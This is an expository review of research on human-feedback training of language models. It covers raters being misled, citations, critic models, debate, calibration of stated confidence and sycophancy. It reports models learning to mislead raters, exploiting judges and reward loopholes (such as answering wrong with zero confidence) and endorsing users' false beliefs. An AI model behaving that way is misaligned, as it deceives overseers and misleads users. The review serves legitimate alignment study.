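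Three minutes is far too little time to read several thousand words, so raters could only search for the relevant part. They would surely have caught more errors if they'd had an afternoon. Wen and colleagues reply that real feedback is often more rushed, because much of it comes from anonymous users who may spend a minute on a comparison.

The programming result is the weakest evidence about human feedback, because the reward came from two fixed tests and involved no human judgement. These tests are much easier to exploit than a reward model that has learned from thousands of varied judgements, although they predicted raters' verdicts nearly as well as one rater's verdicts predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The rise in individual error rates was also barely significant, with only ten raters.

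The Chatbot Arena result is harder to dismiss because nobody designed that reward to be exploitable, and developers use data of this kind to train and compare models. It shows that ordinary preference data can push a model towards errors that people fail to catch, but it doesn't establish how often today's chatbots mislead their raters.

### Answers with quoted sources

One remedy is to have the model quote a source and ask raters whether the quotation supports the claim, which takes less expertise than judging whether the claim is true. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser in which it could search, follow links and save extracts, from which it then wrote an answer. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, each shown with its references. The team used most of these comparisons to train a reward model, which they then used to pick the best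 of 64 candidate answers.

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to answers that people wrote with the same browser 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions built around misconceptions, WebGPT did better than GPT-3, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. But the team did not test directly for subtle hallucinations, because raters found them hard to spot.

Nakano and colleagues also warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if the references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT found an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Citations make such an answer look more authoritative, so users may rely on it more than on an unsourced one.

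DeepMind's GopherCite addressed one part of the problem, invented quotations. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) let the model quote only exact text from a page it had retrieved. Raters then judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. On a set of factual questions, 80% of answers passed both tests. The figure rose to 90% when the system declined to answer the third of questions whose answers the reward model scored lowest.

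A real quotation can support a false claim. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When raters instead compared the same answers, without the quotations, to the correct ones, they found only 22.2% truthful and informative. Some of the quotations came from satire or fiction, or were metaphors. The raters' comments suggest that they often knew the claims weren't literally true, so part of the gap comes from the wording of the task rather than from raters being fooled. A reward based on those ratings would have the same gap.

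Neither project measured whether quotations made raters more accurate. Later data suggest that users may favor answers with citations without checking them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from chatbots with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. In about 800 conversations, the team had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Irrelevant citations were linked to winning almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that leads by one unit in either kind has about a 57% chance of winning. The analysis is correlational, so heavily cited answers may have won partly for other reasons.

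Experts who can open the sources seem less impressed by the number of citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by 102 researchers. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than the other was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, and one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a separate set of 169 comparisons, raters with doctoral training penalised answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. These effects are small, and none of them measures whether a source supported the claim. But the researchers tended to prefer answers with fewer citations, whereas the users' votes favoured more, so a model could learn to add citations or to use them sparingly depending on whose preferences it is trained on.

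### Critiques and fact-checking assistants

Another remedy is to give the rater a second model that looks for faults. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, wrote critiques of computer code for raters to read alongside the code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critic models can also report problems that don't exist, and a rater who trusts them then marks down a good answer.

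Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most detailed test of what kind of help works for raters. The raters had to decide whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only about 60% of the time, and people did better.

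Human judgement is most useful on those 280 sentences, so the team tested nine ways of helping raters judge similar ones. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only the search results and selected quotations. No other form of help produced a significant gain.

The reason is that raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were about 85% accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Even a mistaken assistant may have found useful pages, and raters who didn't see its conclusion could draw their own.

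The best system accepted the assistant's verdict where the assistant was confident and used a majority vote of raters with quotations for the rest. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. This modest gain depends on the assistant's confidence being well calibrated, because nobody checks its confident verdicts, including the wrong ones.

Critiques of finished answers may work better when the judge can test them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. In three of five model pairings, the judge's verdicts were clearly better with the critic than when the judge heard only the proposer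 defend its answer. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so a single critique gave nearly all of the improvement with less computation.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking once they had the critic's assessment, which they treated as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. But Jain and colleagues' raters made similar errors when they had a verdict to rely on.

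### Debate before a judge

Debate goes further than a critique by having two copies of a model argue for opposing answers. A person or a weaker model then decides which is right. Researchers proposed this in 2018, hoping that true claims would be easier to defend than false ones against an equally able opponent. If so, debate could produce more accurate judgements for training, even on questions too hard for the judge alone.

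*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results on debate, which were mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge access to evidence, which a quotation alone can also do.

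Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent test on people, with 507 participants. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For one question, participants had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes such aircraft never flew will probably choose the second answer, which is wrong. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief of this kind. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

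Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the same pattern for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from a single adviser.

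The single adviser resembles ordinary feedback, in which a rater sees an answer along with arguments for it, although real chatbots aren't told to defend a false answer half of the time. Debate looks less impressive on the final scores. The debate group started well below the adviser group and ended at 57.6% correct, when guessing between two options would give 50%. The final gap of nine points between the groups could easily be chance, because they had only about 90 and 80 members. Two other groups read debates before discussing them and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

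Combining judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled several participants' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss their answers did not improve accuracy further. Confidence was informative, because judgements made with at least 75% confidence after the debate were right 74% of the time.

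In other experiments, hearing both sides helped less. One form of help that Jain and colleagues tested was a one-turn debate, in which raters saw an argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The raters' accuracy didn't improve, and they may have ignored both arguments. In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered difficult questions with the help of GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall. GPT-4 was right on three quarters of these questions, so a person who always deferred to it would get 75%. A method that makes people doubt it can lower their accuracy on the questions it gets right enough to cancel the gains on those it gets wrong.

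Replacing the human judge with an AI would make debate cheap enough for training, but AI judges respond less predictably. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The accuracy of most of the other models did not change significantly when they judged without an assigned belief.

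All of these experiments test debate as an aid to judgement. Training models through debate adds optimisation pressure, which caused the harm in the experiments on misleading answers. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that trained models this way. In one, rewards from a weaker AI judge improved the debaters' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models trained through debate exploited the reward less than models given standard training with AI feedback.

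### Expert raters and more time

The most direct remedy is to use better raters or give them more time. Practice alone also improves accuracy. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after earlier rounds of fact-checking, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations that had helped before no longer made a significant difference, and showing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. Help that suits novices can therefore hinder experienced raters, so a developer would have to keep testing it.

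Careful selection is not enough to stop people from being misled. The raters whose errors rose so sharply in Wen and colleagues' study had already passed a screening. For the question task, the researchers trained 45 recruits and kept the best 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, especially if they agreed blindly with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20.

Extra time helps raters only if they have something to check answers against. The first of the two reward models for the question task was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose sharply. But those people were judges in a debate experiment in which they couldn't see the passage. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who could read the passage for as long as they liked. Readers with both the text and enough time could therefore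 find the errors, but each judgement took several times as much work.

Checking an answer through open-ended research is less reliable than checking it against a fixed text. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and could look things up online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Someone who expects an answer to be right can usually find a page that seems to support it. Guidance from GPT-4 on how to research its claims gave no overall advantage.

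Hiring several raters per answer is simpler than finding experts, and it works well against careless mistakes. On the sentences that were hardest for Jain and colleagues' assistant, raters who had quotations were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. Independent errors tend to cancel out this way. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time.

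Majority voting makes errors more likely when a wrong answer fools most people. If three raters judge independently and each has a 65.1% chance of accepting a wrong answer, as after training with the first reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment, the majority accepts it 72% of the time.

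## How feedback changes the confidence a model expresses

People who can't check an answer often judge it by how sure it sounds. Feedback could therefore reduce the harm of wrong answers by teaching models to express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. But raters tend to prefer assertive text, and after training, models often express more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

### Probability, stated confidence and tone

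A language model gives every possible answer a probability. For the capital of Australia, it might give "Canberra" 85% and "Sydney" 12%. Users normally don't see these numbers. The model can also state its confidence, either as a number or in a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", but that statement is generated text and may not match the probability. Readers also infer confidence from tone. "The capital is Canberra" sounds certain even though it doesn't mention confidence.

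In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 assess political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. How assertive its explanations sounded to people was only weakly related to an estimate of the model's internal certainty. When that certainty was low, the explanations still sounded much too sure.

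Training can change a model's probabilities, stated confidence and tone separately, so a result about one may not hold for the others.

### Calibration error in ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and states its confidence each time. It states 90% for five answers and gets four of them right. It states 50% for the other five and gets three right. In the first group it was right 80% of the time, 10 points less than it stated, and in the second 60% of the time, 10 points more. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

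calibration error = 5/10 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.5| = 0.10

The error is 10 points, where zero would be perfect. The model's average confidence was 70% and it got 70% of the questions right, so comparing the averages would not have revealed the error.

A model with low calibration error may still not warn users which answers are likely to be wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that a model can reach zero calibration error by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If it states 70% confidence in each of ten answers and gets seven right, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help users identify the three wrong answers.

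Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random would score 0.5 on average, and giving every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one would score 1. The ten answers in the example score 0.62.

### Why training disturbs a model's probabilities

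The best-known before-and-after comparison is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. They cover part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the model's confidence is the probability it gives each option. The base model's calibration error was 0.007, and after later training, which included RLHF, it was 0.074, about ten times as large.

Base models tend to be well calibrated because training on text prediction corrects probabilities that are too high or too low, as in Kalai and colleagues' proof. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this calibration extends to the meaning of a whole answer, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the most common answer's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested were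 well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Preference training lacks the correction that text prediction provides. It can make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. Fifty samples from such a model would nearly all agree, even if the answer was wrong.

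Feedback training can worsen calibration even without rater bias. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that DPO made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model less well calibrated, although the preferred answer in each training pair was the correct label and the rejected one was usually a random wrong label or an empty reply. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels, by contrast, produced well-calibrated confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning rewarding only correct answers to mathematical problems made already overconfident models more overconfident.

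Supervised fine-tuning can also make models overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that this happened on MMLU after training on example instructions and responses, whichever dataset the developers used. The chat format may also affect confidence. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier researchers had tested such models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. Human preferences may therefore explain only part of the change in GPT-4.

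### Reward models that favour confident answers

In tests from 2023 on trivia, science and common misconceptions, the confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the calibration error. Their stated confidence could still be too high, and preference training seems to raise it.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested two models before and after preference training, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other with DPO. The models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread across the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards.

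To find out why, Leng and colleagues took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence rating to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently scored the copy with the high rating above the other, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair. Preference datasets rarely include such ratings, so the reward models probably didn't learn this directly. They may have learned to score assertive text higher because raters prefer it, and generalized this to numerical ratings, but the experiment didn't test that.

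Leng and colleagues write that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, but their own results are less consistent. Llama 3 had a lower calibration error afterwards in nine of twelve tests, and Mistral's changes were mostly small and went in both directions.

Rising accuracy can explain the improvement in calibration. On school mathematics problems with written-out steps, reinforcement learning raised Llama 3's accuracy from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, or 98.5% before training and 99.6% after. Its stated confidence therefore still gave almost no warning of wrong answers.

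Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first retrains the reward model on answers with confidence ratings attached, so that it favours high confidence on the answers raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model as it is. A program removes the stated confidence from an answer, has the reward model score the rest, and compares the score with a running average of earlier scores:

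reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer one point below average, the gain and loss are reversed.

On a set of everyday reasoning questions, ordinary reinforcement learning left Llama 3 with a calibration error of 17 points. The first correction reduced this to 12 points and the second to 5, while accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%. But discrimination was only 0.56 to 0.58 in all three cases. The corrections probably worked mainly by lowering confidence on right and wrong answers alike, and the model got no better at identifying its wrong answers.

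Neither correction needs a list of right answers, so developers could use either for open-ended questions. But both use raters' approval as a stand-in for correctness. If raters approve a persuasive wrong answer, the corrected reward will teach the model to state high confidence in it.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

If the right answers are known, developers can reward accurate confidence directly with a proper scoring rule. This is a reward that is highest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The most common one uses the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

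Brier score = (c − z)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 90% confidence, it scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it states 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is the lowest possible average, because the average is always 0.21 plus the squared distance between the stated confidence and 0.7.

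The penalty needs to use the squared distance between c and z. With the plain distance, a model that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% confidence and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so training would reward overconfidence.

When the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and giving 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward on mathematics and reading questions, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Under rewards that can be exploited this way, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

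Adding one point for a right answer closes the loophole. A model that has a chance p of being right and states exactly p then earns p² on average, so it always earns more by giving an answer that is more likely to be right. Tan and colleagues prove that this reward is a weighted average of the scoring scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed for abstention, taken over all confidence thresholds with more weight on the low ones.

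If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as correctness, the average reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%, so a model does better on hard questions by giving up. Tan and colleagues tested this on reading questions after removing some of the source material. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 21% to 10% on the hard questions and from 63% to 53% on the easy ones. It reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but made hardly any difference on another, so models don't always learn to exploit a flawed reward.

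Tan and colleagues also compared eight rewards without the loophole. Rewarding correctness alone left models the most overconfident. On one mathematics dataset, the Brier reward with the one-point bonus and a variant that penalises overconfidence more heavily both produced well-calibrated confidence. But the model trained with the harsher variant got only 29% of the hard questions in a more difficult dataset right, compared with 40% for the Brier reward and 42% for correctness alone. The Brier reward with the bonus therefore looks like the safest choice so far, although Tan and colleagues tested only small models.

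### When a model almost never states low confidence

Even a good reward can teach a model only about the confidence levels the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per mathematics question from each of three open models. The models expressed confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of the answers, and their confidence was high for wrong answers too.

If a model states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 attempts, training will rarely reveal that stating 40% would have received a higher reward. Wang and colleagues prove that how often a model states a confidence level limits how much training can adjust that level, so the rarest levels change most slowly.

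Training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with the Brier reward and the one-point bonus reduced its calibration error but did not improve discrimination, because the model mostly moved between a few high confidence levels. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a harder mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was less than 10% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The team samples 50 answers to each question and scores each answer 100% if right and 0% if wrong. Each answer's target confidence is halfway between its own score and the success rate on that question. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 60%, so the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The team then picks the same number of examples for each target level, which gives the model practice at stating low confidence.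 The model learns to state confidence from all the examples but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it does not imitate mistakes.

The results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other subjects, were:

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59% | 34 points | 47 points |
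| Reward for correctness only | 64% | 32 points | 52 points |
| Brier reward with bonus | 65% | 14 points | 31 points |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward with bonus | 67% | 9 points | 18 points |

CalibSFT also improved calibration and discrimination with four other reinforcement learning methods. The training questions were all mathematical, and the calibration error on other subjects was still large, at 18 points. With an error that size, answers given with 90% confidence could easily be right only 72% of the time.

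In these experiments, a program set the rewards by comparing each answer with a known correct one. Raters' preferences played no part, so the improvement is evidence for training with answer keys rather than for human feedback. This method can't be used on questions that have no answer key, such as whether to change jobs or how to handle a family quarrel.

### How people respond to hedges

Better calibration helps users only if they act on it, and people can do so when warnings appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI partner and chose at each turn whether to accept its contribution. In one condition, the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns on which the AI was wrong, and acceptance of these errors fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns fell from 79% to 74%, a drop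 small enough to be chance.

No developer knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the experiment also tested hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. These hedges appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell by 16 points, but acceptance of correct turns fell by 18. Neither change was statistically significant, and with so few turns the experiment could have missed a real effect. Still, imprecisely placed hedges may reduce trust in correct answers as much as in wrong ones.

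The hedges that models add unprompted are an even poorer guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. A user who trusted every answer without a hedge would accept three quarters of the errors. Using wording to tell right answers from wrong ones scored 0.56, barely better than chance. When questions left out who or what they were about, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

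There is less evidence on whether users rate hedged answers lower. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study scored assertive texts higher, but they were paid raters and had not asked the questions themselves. Instructions may also change this preference. InstructGPT's raters were told to reward humility and may have favoured hedged answers.

Instructions can't solve the whole problem, because a rater who can't tell whether an answer is right also can't tell whether it needs a hedge. If raters simply mark hedged answers down, training on their scores will remove useful warnings along with needless ones, and if they mark them up, the model will learn to hedge everything.

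## How a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is affirming a user's beliefs, actions or self-image when accuracy or sound judgement would not support it. Questions often reveal what the user already believes. For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that they think it does. It does not, so a sycophantic answer would confirm a false belief. The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that confirm the user's view, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce them.

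### Early evidence

Ethan Perez and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each prompt, a user gives a short biography that reveals their views on politics, philosophy or AI research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored the biography would side with the user about half of the time. Large base models already tended to side with the user, and RLHF neither strengthened nor removed the tendency, according to the account in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). But the role of feedback was in doubt from the start, because a blogger who repeated part of the test in 2023 found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models and clear agreement with users only in later instruction-tuned models.

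*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provides the main evidence that human raters' preferences contribute to sycophancy. The researchers found sycophancy in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task, then looked for its source in existing preference data. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models also preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Selecting answers for high reward sometimes made them less truthful, but the paper did not explain why this happened only in some cases.

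### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when a preference for agreement becomes sycophancy. If a prompt contains a false belief, the possible answers can be sorted into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsement and a correction show which kind raters prefer.

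Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an endorsement gets a reward 1 point above the correction's if 73% of raters prefer it, and 1 point below if 27% do. The reward gap is the average of these differences over all mixed pairs. When it is positive, the reward model scores endorsements above corrections on average. Shapira and colleagues prove this for a reward model with unlimited data and choices that fit the formula exactly. If the choices fit only roughly, the gap is still positive as long as the raters' bias is large enough compared with the errors in the fit.

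Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without the average reward gap favoring it. Suppose that nine in ten endorsements each beat a correction 73% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that it loses 99.99% of the time. Raters then choose the endorsement over the correction about 66% of the time, yet the average gap is slightly below zero, because a near-certain loss counts about nine times as much as a mild win.

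Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Ordinary users seem to share this preference, since Stanford (2026) reports that people prefer sycophantic models for personal advice. Raters may also share the user's misconception. If that is a major cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

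### From the reward gap to behaviour

The next step treats the reward as fixed and asks what training does with it. Let k stand for optimisation pressure, which is 1/β in the RLHF objective, so that the ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k × reward) and rescales. The main theorem follows from this:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(k × r)) / Z

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't, and r is the answer's reward. Cov is the covariance over the answers that the base model (the model before this training) would give, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Z is the average of e^(k × r) over the same answers, and dividing by it keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The change in agreement equals the covariance between A and e^(k × r), divided by Z. Training therefore increases agreement exactly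 when endorsements are over-represented among the answers with high reward.

Because every answer here either endorses or corrects, the formula simplifies to

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of the base model's answers that endorse the belief, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(k × r) among endorsements and corrections.

Suppose a base model endorses a user's false belief 40% of the time, and raters prefer the endorsement to a correction 73% of the time. Every endorsement then has a reward of 1 and every correction a reward of 0. At a pressure of 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1, and Z is 0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.69. Endorsement rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.72 / 1.69 = 0.24, from 40% to 64%. If raters prefer the correction by the same margin, endorsement falls to 20%. The base model and the pressure are the same in both cases, so the raters' preference determines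 whether endorsement rises or falls.

The size of the change depends on how confident the model was in the right answer before training. If it endorsed the false belief only 2% of the time, the rate rises to about 5%, because p × (1 − p) is very small. Such confidence protects the model only when the pressure is modest, although Shapira and colleagues conclude that it effectively eliminates the problem. In both examples, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 2.72. At a pressure of 10, it would multiply them by about 22,000, and the 2% rate would rise to 99.8%.

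Strong pressure can also reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose again that every endorsement has a reward of 1, and that 99 corrections in 100 have a reward of 0, but one is so well written that it has a reward of 5. At a pressure of 1, endorsement rises from 40% to 42%. At a pressure of 2, it falls to 2%, because the model gives the excellent correction nearly every time. If the rare, highly rewarded answer is instead a persuasive endorsement, strong pressure can turn a fall in endorsement into a rise.

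The theory also covers best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the best of N answers, as in WebGPT. A larger N corresponds to higher pressure.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user either made a wrong suggestion or objected to the model's first answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" They generated 128 answers to each prompt, half under hidden instructions to support the user and half under hidden instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

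On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the average endorsement scored higher than the average correction. The share was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger model did not help. A share of this size is high for a signal that developers use to improve models, although the average correction scored higher on most prompts.

The gap also predicted how best-of-N selection behaved. As N grew, it picked more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fewer on the other prompts. The formula more or less guarantees this if the gap is the same for any model's answers, but the test was still worthwhile because the researchers had measured the gap on answers from different models. In a separate comparison of just two models, a version of Llama 3 trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version with only supervised fine-tuning.

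The different instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. Answers written to support the user were probably also warmer and less hedged, and reward models may score that style higher regardless of agreement. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### How strongly raters prefer agreement

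The theory does not specify how biased raters actually are. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured this bias in three datasets of human comparisons. One is the Anthropic dataset on which Li and colleagues' models lost accuracy, and another comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. The third, Community Alignment, collects choices from people in five countries to capture diverse values. An AI grader gave each claim a user made a label such as valid, invalid or contested, then scored how far each answer agreed with the claim. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

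| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

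The gap in the last two rows is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreeing is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore think the data weaken the simple explanation that feedback teaches flattery because people like to hear it. But Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid, which is the harmful case. A reward model may also learn to favour agreement from the many examples with valid claims, then favour it when claims are false.

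A small bias can have a large effect under strong optimisation. Leaving out ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in about 59% of the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. If the same gap applied to false beliefs, the model that started at 40% would rise to 49% at a pressure of 1 and to 96% at a pressure of 10. These figures only illustrate the formula, since the 59% covers true and false beliefs together.

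### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Most sycophancy may arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, at every major stage of training. They used three tests of sycophancy, including the opinion test by Perez and colleagues. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

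This is good evidence that the preference stage adds little in these models, but weaker evidence about human preferences. The comparisons for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came from AI models and AI judges, so human raters had little direct part in that stage. Much of the text for supervised fine-tuning also came from leading chatbots already trained on preferences. Human preferences could have entered through that text, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

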